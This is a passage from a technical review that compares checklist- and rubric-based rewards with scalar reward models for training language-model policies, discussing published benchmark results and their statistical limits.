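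The two reward models are also related. ArmoRM's scores determined the preferred response in 73% of Skywork's training pairs, and people labelled only about 17%, so the two models may well share blind spots.

### Constraint tests and pairwise tests

Three of the five benchmarks measure whether answers meet constraints. IFEval averages four measures of how often answers obey the rules, InFoBench reports the share of requirements met, and FollowBench reports the share of requests on which an answer meets every constraint. AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, and Arena-Hard, which corrects for style, report win rates against answers from GPT-4 models. In the last two rows of the table, the same 72-billion-parameter judge has no checklist and gives either one overall rating or ratings on four fixed qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty).

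| Scorer used for training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 42.8 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 | 50.3 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 | 48.4 |
| 72B judge, one overall rating | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 | 44.4 |
| 72B judge, four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 38.7 | 47.9 |

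(Two of the published averages don't match the scores behind them, which give Skywork 76.4 on IFEval and the four-quality judge 70.1 on FollowBench.)

The checklist policy did best on all three constraint tests, and the Skywork policy did best on both pairwise tests. On AlpacaEval, the checklist policy also trailed ArmoRM and the four-quality judge. These results are roughly what one would expect if each kind of reward mainly improves what it measures.

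The claim in the paper's title is based on consistency, since checklists were the only signal that improved all five results. That matters to a developer who can't risk making anything worse. But the overall ranking depends on the mix of tests. Across the five benchmarks, the average gain over the starting policy was 3.5 points with checklists and 2.7 with Skywork. If the two kinds of test counted equally, the gains would be 3.5 and 3.3, nearly a tie. The title would fit the results more closely if it said that checklists are better specifically at making a model follow detailed instructions.

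Both types of reward also produced gains on benchmarks that favor the other, and these gains are harder to dismiss. The checklist policy gained 5.6 points on Arena-Hard, three quarters of Skywork's gain. ArmoRM came within a point of checklists on InFoBench, so preference rewards can also train a policy to meet requirements.

The constraint results depend on how strictly answers are checked. On IFEval, the checklist policy improved only on the "loose" measures, which clean up an answer slightly before checking it, and barely changed on the strict ones. Skywork's policy got worse only on the strict measures, so it may mostly have become less exact about format. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that small differences on IFEval are probably noise.

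FollowBench is stronger evidence for checklists. On requests with five constraints, checklist training raised the share of answers that met all of them from 54.4% to 61.8%, while training with Skywork raised it slightly, to 56.5%. The Skywork policy's largest loss was on requests with one constraint, where the share fell from 87.4% to 79.6%. So difficulty with long lists of constraints doesn't by itself explain Skywork's lower average.

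The researchers suspect that checklists teach a policy to attend to the whole request. They point to FollowBench's "content" constraints, which narrow what an open-ended answer should cover. The checklist policy scored 66.4% on these, compared with 60.0% for the starting policy and 52.8% for the Skywork policy. However, the published content scores are all multiples of 0.8, as they would be with 125 test cases. If so, the checklist policy beat the starting policy by only eight cases. When checklist training used only the judge or only the programs, the policy's content score fell below its starting score. Programs rarely apply to content, so it is hard to see why adding them to the judge would turn a loss into a gain, and chance probably played a part.

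The weakness on AlpacaEval may not be inherent to checklists. In *Check Your Work*, Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to questions that separate the sampled answers and less to questions that nearly every answer passes. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, this raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 11.8%, a larger gain than from earlier checklist methods or reward models that score the answer as a whole. A checklist's weights reflect how much each requirement matters, but training also depends on which requirements the policy sometimes misses.

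### Accurate reward models that train less well

Viswanathan and colleagues also ran the checklist scorer on RewardBench. These are the percentages of pairs in which each scorer scored the better answer higher. Skywork's Chat figure comes from Liu and colleagues.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Chat Hard | 89.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| Safety | 93.0 | 90.5 | 71.4 |
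| Reasoning | 98.1 | 97.3 | 88.5 |

Skywork beat checklists in every category, and ArmoRM beat them in all but Chat Hard. The test is a little unfair to checklists, because the researchers wrote these without sample answers, and checklists written that way had also done worse in training. The low safety score probably comes from the method itself, since questions drawn from a harmful request will tend to favour an answer that complies with it. The researchers don't offer checklists as a substitute for safety training.

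Probably the main reason a scorer can predict preferences better and still train a policy less reliably is that RewardBench has no category for precise constraints. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has one, with instructions such as answering without the letter "u". The scorer must pick the one answer out of four that obeys, so guessing yields 25%. Malik and colleagues report 40.3% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on this category, compared with 94.2% on safety. A reward model like that can top a leaderboard and still often score an answer that breaks the user's rule highest, which fits the losses on IFEval and FollowBench. A newer Skywork model reaches 66.3%, so the weakness isn't a fixed limit of preference reward models.

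A second reason is that a benchmark's pairs differ from the pairs that matter in training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that in reinforcement learning a reward model scores only the policy's own answers to the training prompts. Its accuracy on other models' answers can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the policy's answers.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap between two scores. Razin and colleagues proved that training can be very slow even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, if it gives the policy's likely answers nearly equal rewards. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the variance of those rewards to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes that minimum ten times longer. But their proof covers methods such as GRPO that use the size of the reward. DPO uses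 only which answer won, so the proof can't directly explain the checklist results.

The size of the score gaps mattered when the researchers chose which pairs to keep. Skywork gave two good sentences with the word "dense" scores of 33.1 and 8.0, a gap of 25.1. Its gap between the correct Spanish translation and the jumble was 25.5. Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps would therefore treat a matter of taste much like a complete failure. The checklist judge gave the two "dense" sentences 97.3 and 96.6, so the researchers would probably have dropped that pair using its scores. This is only an illustration, and Skywork and the checklist judge scored the same answer higher in all three pairs that the paper prints.

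Finally, an average treats all mistakes as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives. Others help, because a policy can get stuck on a common, mediocre answer, and a reward that wrongly marks that answer down pushes the policy towards something better. Accuracy measures that allow for this usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory uses simplified policies and, again, does not cover DPO.

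Other experiments have also found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict how well it trains a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse policies after training. *R-Align* (2026) describes two judge models with similar benchmark accuracy, each used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests. Which judge produces the better policy can also depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501. By that point, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was ahead at 542.

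Benchmark accuracy is useful for predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 sampled answers, the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. But picking an answer once is a much easier test of a reward model than training a policy on it. Liu and colleagues got later versions of Skywork-Reward to score even higher on RewardBench, but held them back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gain was overfitting.

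### A larger judge and a narrow set of models

The checklist policy was trained using a 72-billion-parameter judge from its own Qwen2.5 family, while Skywork has 27 billion parameters and ArmoRM has 8 billion. Neither the judge's size nor its family is enough to explain the results, because the same judge did much worse without a checklist. When it gave each answer one overall rating, training on those ratings lowered four of the five scores. Training the policy to imitate the large model's own answers was worse still, cutting the Arena-Hard score from 42.8 to 29.2. The judge was clearly more effective with a checklist, but the experiment doesn't test whether the checklist method would beat Skywork with a judge of Skywork's size.

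Training was also offline. The policy wrote its answers once, before any updates, so the scorer never graded its later outputs. That limits reward hacking, so the results provide little evidence of how either reward would perform under long reinforcement learning with GRPO. The overviews in the early experiments suggest that checklists would need monitoring there too.

The comparison with reward models covers only one starting policy. In the abstract of the paper's conference version, Viswanathan and colleagues report that checklist training also improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, using answers those models hadn't written. Results were mixed when training began from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't yet been trained as an assistant. Checklists raised its IFEval average from 38.7 to 46.2 but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 24.1 to 21.6. On FollowBench, checklist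 training scored 51.7, below the 55.8 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

People judged some of the checklists in this work, but no one compared the trained policies' answers in a blind test. The lack of human comparisons matters most for the split between Skywork and checklists, because a model judged both pairwise tests. Human readers might also prefer the Skywork policy's answers, or they might penalize answers more heavily for ignoring part of a request.

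## Medicine and science: rubrics against direct scoring by a judge

Viswanathan and colleagues found that a large judge trained a better policy when the judge had a checklist. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in medicine and science. Their baselines are judge models that score each answer from 1 to 10, with or without a reference answer. Scale AI, the company behind the work, has called these baselines "preference-based", which is misleading because the study didn't train a preference reward model. Its results therefore can't show that a rubric reward beats one, but they do show how much a rubric adds when the judge stays the same, which Zhang and colleagues' medical experiment left open.

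The policy, Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question. The training judge, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, scored them, and GRPO updated the policy on those scores for 300 steps. The researchers built two datasets with a reference answer for every question. RaR-Medicine has 20,166 questions, half of them about diagnosis. RaR-Science has 20,625 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, chosen to match GPQA-Diamond.

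o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics from these reference answers. Their instructions included a sample criterion for a question about stones in the ureter, which requires an answer to name a helical CT scan without contrast as the most sensitive test. The finished rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the instructed minimum of seven. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports between 6 and 11 criteria per rubric in a sample of 1,500 science questions.

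The rubric reward that worked best uses implicit aggregation, so the judge still gives one score from 1 to 10. Almost the only difference from direct scoring is that the judge's prompt includes the rubric.

### Results on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond

These are the results, in percent, from the first version of the paper (July 2025). The HealthBench scores cover 1,000 conversations.

| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
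|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| None (Alibaba's finished assistant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 23.6 | 36.0 |
| Direct score | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Score against a reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Four generic criteria, explicit | 24.7 | 34.9 |
| o3-mini rubrics, explicit | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, explicit | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| o3-mini rubrics, implicit | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, implicit | 31.9 | 36.6 |

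The best rubric runs beat direct scoring by a relative 28% on HealthBench and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report gains of up to 31% and 7%.

A reference answer helped the judge almost as much as a rubric did. The best rubric runs beat the reference-answer baseline by only 0.4 points on HealthBench and 0.9 on GPQA-Diamond. The small gap is unsurprising, since o3-mini and GPT-4o had written the rubrics from the same reference answers.

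GPQA-Diamond is the better test because its questions have known answers and longer responses don't score higher. The policy was trained on open-ended questions and then did better on multiple-choice ones, so it must have learned more than how to raise GPT-4o-mini's scores. The transfer is still fairly narrow, because the training questions cover similar topics and the rubrics reward the facts and conclusions in the reference answer. A policy that gets better at reaching correct answers to physics questions should also get better at picking them out of four options. Scoring against a reference answer transferred about as well, which suggests that the gain comes mostly from giving the judge the right answer, whether as a rubric or as a reference.

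The gain is also small. The 4.5-point lead over direct scoring in the table amounts to nine of the 198 questions, and a 7% relative gain on an accuracy of 35% would be about five questions. Gunjal and colleagues averaged four evaluations with the options in different orders, but this doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

A later experiment found even less improvement from training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a newer policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same datasets with five different judges. Averaged over ten answer orders, the untrained policy scored 37.0% on GPQA-Diamond, and the five trained policies scored between 36.1% and 38.4%. The experiment had no direct-scoring baseline on this test, so it doesn't contradict the original comparison. The results suggest that this kind of training adds at most one or two percentage points for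 that policy.

### What a reference answer adds to a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. Four of these runs separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge scores with a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

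In the bottom row, o3-mini saw the reference answer when writing the rubric, and the judge saw only the rubric. A rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. The reference answer added 7.8 points without a rubric and 3.9 with one. The two partly substitute for each other, but combining them was clearly best. The first version of the paper says that even the weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" scoring against a reference answer, but the lead is 0.3 points, far too small to support that.

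Part of the rubrics' advantage could come from the knowledge of the model that writes them, as in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues. To test this, Gunjal and colleagues had several models write rubrics without reference answers. GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and those from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to 31.9%. GPT-4o-mini's rubrics led to 32.7%, though it was also the judge and so added no medical knowledge the judge lacked. Direct scoring had reached 23.9%, so most of the gain came from having a model write down criteria before judging. They didn't repeat this test on GPQA-Diamond, so some of the gain may come from practice at covering the points on HealthBench's lists.

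Rubrics written by people led to a score of 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% for rubrics o3-mini wrote using reference answers. That gap means little, because another run with what appears to be the same o3-mini setup scored 37.2%, and the two o3-mini runs differ by more than the human and synthetic rubrics do. The result is still encouraging for developers, because a model seems to need only one good answer per prompt to write a useful rubric.

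The content of the criteria mattered more than their weights. Four generic criteria (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness) reached 29.0%, and rubrics with only the essential criteria reached 35.6%. The full rubric reached 37.2%, slightly less than it did without weights (37.6%) or without pitfalls (38.4%). The researchers suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because a model struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. The instructions have many of them begin with "Does not mention", but the scoring treats a pitfall as a criterion that good answers satisfy. A judge that read such a criterion literally would give credit for the omission.

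### Approved answers against damaged copies

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether a rubric helps a judge recognize the better of two answers. They took 3,027 HealthBench conversations that came with an ideal answer vetted by clinicians. OpenAI's o3 wrote a worse version of each ideal answer, for instance by removing a safety warning or adding a subtle medical error, and people checked that it was worse. Judges ranging from a 3-billion-parameter model to o3-mini rated both versions from 1 to 10. They gave the ideal answer the higher rating more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most.

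Nobody ranked natural answers here, although the paper presents the result as better alignment with human preferences. Each rejected answer is a damaged copy of the approved one. Much of the damage is missing or falsified details, which a list of required details is well suited to catch. The best-performing rubrics were written from reference answers, probably HealthBench's ideal answers. If so, they had the further advantage that each was based on one of the two answers the judge was rating. Rubrics written without a reference answer also beat direct scoring, though by less. Pairs of natural answers can be much harder for a rubric, as Zhang and colleagues found with strong answers.

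Training a policy with each judge is a more direct test, and the rubric's benefit varied between judges. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. The gain was 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter judge, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter one, and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini. It was largest with the smallest judge but showed no clear trend with size among the others.

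### Regrading by an independent judge

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers. If it tends to overrate a certain kind of answer, the policy can learn to write that kind and receive inflated scores in the evaluation too. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in policies they had trained on RaR-Medicine with implicit aggregation. They had GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from a different family, grade the same saved answers to 3,931 English HealthBench conversations.

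| Training judge | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini (RaRE) | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |

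The two policies trained only with OpenAI judges lost the most points when the grader changed. The GPT-4o policy was nearly level with the best single-judge policies under the first grader but nearly last under the second. The three policies trained with one judge from another company lost 1.3 points on average. If the second grader is generally stricter by that amount, the GPT-4o-mini policy lost 1.8 points beyond the effect of stricter grading, and the GPT-4o policy lost 3.8. Each had gained about 8 points over the untrained policy under the first grader. By this rough estimate, nearly half of the GPT-4o policy's apparent gain came from preferences shared by its training judge and the first grader.

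RaRE, the method in the first row, uses two judges that rate each answer from 1 to 5. Instead of taking a judge's rating at face value, it reads the probability $p(k)$ that the judge assigns to each rating $k$. From these it computes the expected rating $E$, the variance $V$, and a weight that is lower for an unsure judge:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k), \qquad V = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (k-E)^2\,p(k), \qquad c = \frac{1}{1+V}$$

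The reward is the weighted average of the two expected ratings, divided by 5. Suppose one judge is certain of a 4 and the other is split evenly between 2 and 4. Their expected ratings are 4 and 3, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the reward is about 0.73. If the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the group average, so GRPO neither reinforces nor discourages that answer.

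RaRE's score barely changed under the new grader, but using several judges doesn't explain this by itself. The score of the policy trained with DeepSeek alone changed even less, and the policy trained with Gemini and DeepSeek lost 2.5 points. RaRE's lead may also be partly due to a lucky choice of cutoff for disagreement. On half of HealthBench, a cutoff of 1.0 points gave 23.5%, which is below the untrained policy's score, while 1.2 gave 36.5% and 1.4 gave 33.7%. These uneven results suggest that single training runs vary a lot. The published margins of error, about one point on HealthBench, account only for the sampling of conversations.

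The training logs show one way a shared taste can arise. In four further runs, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, disagreed enough to trigger the filter on about a quarter of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. One rubric required an answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy answered that overriding it could be justified, and GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Leniency towards particular mistakes can teach the policy to make them, whereas equal leniency towards every answer would cancel out in GRPO.

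All the regraded policies had trained on rubrics, so the test doesn't show how a policy trained with direct scoring would do. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to train both the rubric policies and the baselines, so part of any inflation should cancel when comparing them. The rest could plausibly explain the rubrics' 4-point lead over scoring with a reference answer, but probably not their 12-point lead over direct scoring.

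## Rubric generators trained on preference pairs, against scalar reward models

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly prompted a model to write the rubrics, and a judge with no special training applied them. In 2026, several groups trained small models to do both jobs, mostly on the same kind of labelled pairs used to train scalar reward models. If this works, the labels become criteria that people can read, and developers no longer need a large judge during training.

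Rubric generators and scalar reward models both learn from preferences, but the two were never trained on the same pairs in these experiments, so differences in their results can't be attributed to the form of the reward alone. The scalar model is usually Skywork-Reward-V2, which learned from 26 million pairs. The rubric generators learn from far fewer labels but also use rubrics or verdicts from larger models.

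### How a preference label trains a rubric

An early example is OpenRubrics (2025), which Liu and Wang describe in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026). A teacher model reads the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt and proposes criteria that separate them. A small model then learns to write such criteria from the prompt alone, and a second small model, the judge, learns to pick the better of two answers using the criteria. The two small models form a reward model called Rubric-RM. Its successor, Rubric-ARM, adds reinforcement learning that alternates between improving the rubric generator and improving the judge. Both systems are awkward to use with GRPO because they compare two answers at a time, while GRPO needs a score for each answer.

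Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, built a version that scores answers one at a time. The generator and the judge both start from Qwen3-8B. Each criterion is either a hard rule, with a weight of 3, or a principle, with a weight of 1. The judge gives a verdict of true or false on each one, but the score uses the probabilities behind the verdict:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,\big(p_j^{\text{true}} - p_j^{\text{false}}\big)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

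Suppose a rubric has one hard rule and two principles, and two answers pass all three. Ordinary scoring gives both answers a 1, but scoring that uses the judge's confidence can break the tie. If the judge is 99%, 90% and 80% sure of its verdicts on the first answer, and 95%, 90% and 60% sure on the second, the scores become 0.87 and 0.74.

That only helps if the judge's confidence correlates with quality. On pairs from InFoBench, the judge's probabilities broke 98 of 140 ties correctly, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On pairs from IFBench, another instruction-following test, they did no better than chance, breaking 68 of 115 ties correctly compared with 67 for random probabilities. The method did preserve most of the verdicts that were already right.

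Training starts with a warm-up on OpenRubrics' rubrics and on verdicts from GPT-5-mini. After that, preference labels are the only supervision. In the judge's turn, the judge scores each answer several times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is above the rejected answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns one if it is below the preferred answer's average. If the true gap between the answers is $\Delta$ and each score has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a correct comparison is

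$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $n$ is the number of scores per answer. With a gap as large as the noise, a comparison of two single scores is right 76% of the time. Averaging six scores on the other side raises this to 82%, so the judge gets a cleaner training signal from the same label.

During its turn, the generator writes several rubrics for a prompt, and the frozen judge scores both answers under each. A rubric earns +1 if the preferred answer scores higher and −1 otherwise. To discourage padding, the shortest successful rubric earns 1.1 when the successful ones average five or more criteria.

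Like the Bradley–Terry loss, this objective is based only on which answer should rank higher, so it can reward criteria that don't belong to the task. If labellers tended to prefer long answers, training will reward a criterion about covering the topic in depth. A developer can read that criterion and delete it, which isn't possible with the same bias in a scalar reward model.

### Policies trained with Rubric-ARROW and Skywork

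In the closest comparison, Jiang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same policy as in the checklist experiments, with several rewards. The IFEval column shows the average of the four published accuracies, and the AlpacaEval columns show win rates.

| Training reward | IFEval | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
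| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 77.9 | 50.5 | 45.6 |
| Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | 79.0 | 51.4 | 44.9 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 50.9 | 49.3 |

Rubric-ARROW led Skywork by 2.8 points on IFEval, where a rubric reward has the advantage. On AlpacaEval, whose pairwise format ought to suit Skywork, the two policies nearly tied on raw win rate, but Rubric-ARROW led by 3.7 points after the correction for length. The correction lowered the win rate of Skywork's policy by 4.9 points and that of Rubric-ARROW's by 1.6, so longer answers probably accounted for more of the Skywork policy's wins. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points, so the 3.7-point lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

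The warm-up version roughly matched Skywork on AlpacaEval, and training on preference labels then added 4.4 points to its length-controlled win rate. This is decent evidence that the labels improved the rubric reward beyond what GPT-5-mini had supplied. Skywork may also have been at a disadvantage, because the version used here is based on Llama 3.1, while the policy and the rubric models are from the Qwen family.

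Rubrics don't always protect against length bias. Jiang and colleagues also list results for OnlineRubrics, a 2025 method that draws new criteria from pairwise comparisons during training. Its policy won 55.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons before the correction for length and 30.4% after it, below the untrained policy's 36.2%.

The DPO results also appear to favour Rubric-ARROW, and more clearly. Its policy reached 80.7 on IFEval, about 4 points above the Skywork policy and nearly 5 above the ArmoRM policy. But the Skywork and ArmoRM scores are copied from Viswanathan and colleagues and seem to have been graded differently. On Arena-Hard with style control, the copied score for the untrained policy is 42.8, while Liu and Wang measured 53.1 for the same model, and Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, measured 53.4. Rubric-ARROW's DPO policy scored 54.3, which is 11.5 points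 above the copied baseline but only about one point above the newer ones. Its four-point lead over Skywork on that measure is therefore very weak evidence that it is better.

Without style control, the three measurements of the untrained policy agree to within two points, and the Skywork policy leads 55.1 to 53.5. On InFoBench, the error is in the other direction. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the scores of the untrained policy and the checklist policy, they got results 2 to 3 points lower than in the original work, so the copied scores of 82.0 for Skywork and 83.5 for ArmoRM are probably too high to compare directly with Rubric-ARROW's 83.6.

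### OpenRS and the accuracy of an untrained judge

*Open Rubric System* (OpenRS; Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the judge untrained and instead uses preference labels to optimize a meta-rubric, a set of instructions for writing rubrics. An automated search edits the meta-rubric and keeps the versions whose verdicts best match about 2,000 labelled pairs. To compare two answers, the judge lists how they differ, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and rates the pair on each criterion from −2 to 2. The weighted average of these ratings determines the verdict. On the benchmarks, the judge compares each pair in both orders and declares a tie if the results conflict.

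These are the percentages of comparisons each scorer got right on four preference benchmarks. The PPE column covers only the Chinese part of that benchmark.

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | PPE | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| OpenRS (Qwen3-235B judge) | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
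| OpenRS (Qwen3-8B judge) | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 |

In the main result, OpenRS averages 89.4, which is 5.1 points above the reported 84.3 for Skywork, the best open scalar model. Skywork's four published scores average 84.1. The OpenRS judge has 235 billion parameters, while the Skywork reward model has 8 billion.

The two Qwen3-8B rows are a fairer comparison, and OpenRS also leads there by 5 points. But its lead comes entirely from RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and Skywork was about 3 points more accurate on the other two benchmarks. JudgeBench labels follow objective correctness, and RM-Bench tests whether a scorer detects subtle errors behind a polished style. A judge that writes out its comparison can work through a problem before giving a verdict, while a scalar model produces its score in one pass. Some of OpenRS's advantage may therefore come from reasoning rather than from the criteria.

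Refining the text clearly matters, at least for the larger judge, whose accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7% to 85.4% with the unrefined starting version.

Jia and colleagues also trained an in-house policy on the same data with three rewards: an unnamed scalar reward model, OpenRS with the 235-billion-parameter judge, and a version of OpenRS that scores answers one at a time. Across five benchmarks, the policy averaged 71.3 with full OpenRS, 69.4 with the one-at-a-time version, and 68.4 with the scalar model. Most of full OpenRS's lead over the scalar model comes from JudgeMark-v2, where the policies scored 54.4 and 43.8. That benchmark tests how well a model judges writing, which is a useful skill but not the same as giving better answers. On the other four benchmarks, the OpenRS policy led by an average of one point, though it trailed by a point on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.

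### RACE and the 9.5-point gap

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger lead over a scalar reward model. Its method, RACE, trains the rubric generator on pairs of the policy's own answers, without preference labels. One Qwen3-8B network serves as both the policy and the rubric generator, and a frozen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters scores the answers. The domains of the 271,000 training prompts include dialogue, mathematics, code and scientific literature.

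RACE tries to fix the ties that stop GRPO from learning. When the judge gives a group of answers nearly the same score, RACE checks whether the answers really are alike. If they are, it drops the group. If they differ, it treats the rubric as the problem and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair. Once too many groups reach uniformly high scores, training switches from the policy to the rubric generator. A new rubric that separates the stored pair by a margin $m$, where the old rubric's margin was $m_{\text{old}}$, earns

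$$\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

The old rubric determines which answer counts as better, so this step adds no outside information. If that rubric ranked the two answers in the wrong order, the generator is rewarded for repeating the mistake.

The published comparison evaluates policies on eight benchmarks after 500 updates. The middle column shows results for a policy trained on fixed rubrics generated by prompting an ordinary Qwen3-8B.

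| Benchmark | Skywork-RM-V2 | Prompted rubrics | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 66.2 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 82.0 | 83.4 | 86.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 46.2 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 56.4 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
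| AGI-Eval (entrance exams) | 81.6 | 83.9 | 87.5 |
| Average | 63.5 | 70.1 | 73.0 |

ZebraLogic and BBH account for 59% of the 9.5-point gap. Without them, the gap would be 5.2 points. GPQA is the only test devoted to science, and RACE leads Skywork on it by 9.9 points. MMLU includes some medical subjects but has no separate score for them here. None of the eight tests involves writing or open-ended advice.

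Prompted rubrics, without co-evolution, account for 6.6 of the 9.5 points. This isn't strong evidence for rubrics in general, because the prompted rubrics were barely informative. With the small judge, they averaged 26.2% on RewardBench 2, about the same as guessing. RACE's rubrics reached 49.2% and Skywork 86.4%. Yet prompted rubrics trained a much better policy than Skywork did.

Razin and colleagues found that accuracy on other models' answers poorly predicts accuracy on the policy's own, which could explain part of this. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3-8B could already do most of these tasks, that weak rubric rewards didn't change its abilities, and that training against Skywork damaged them. The comparison doesn't include the untrained policy, so it can't show whether this explanation is right. But in a separate run with a fixed training schedule, Chen and colleagues doubled the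 training from 500 to 1,000 steps, and the average on five tests rose only from 60.8 to 61.0.

If the simpler explanation is right, the 9.5 points mostly measure harm from the scalar reward. A developer would still want to avoid that harm, but the result wouldn't show that the policy learned to reason from rubrics. The baseline scores also come from earlier reports rather than new runs alongside RACE.

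### Transfer from chat to medicine

Rubrics for everyday chat might still train a policy that gives better medical answers. Yang and colleagues ran the closest test in *Rubrics on Trial*, but they had no scalar baseline, and their rubrics came from a prompted model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rather than a generator trained on preference pairs. They check each proposed criterion in two ways. In one, the model edits an answer that meets the criterion so that it no longer does. In the other, it writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits it to comply. They keep the criterion only if the complying version is better both times.

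Three small policies trained with GRPO on about 2,000 WildChat requests all improved on HealthBench Hard, by 2.0 to 2.8 points on an average of five qualities. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, completeness rose from 13.9 to 19.3 and communication from 51.1 to 55.8, but accuracy rose only from 22.4 to 22.9. The same policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 19.3 points, or 9.5 after correcting for length, so longer answers probably explain some of the gain in completeness. It is unknown whether a scalar reward would have transferred better or worse.

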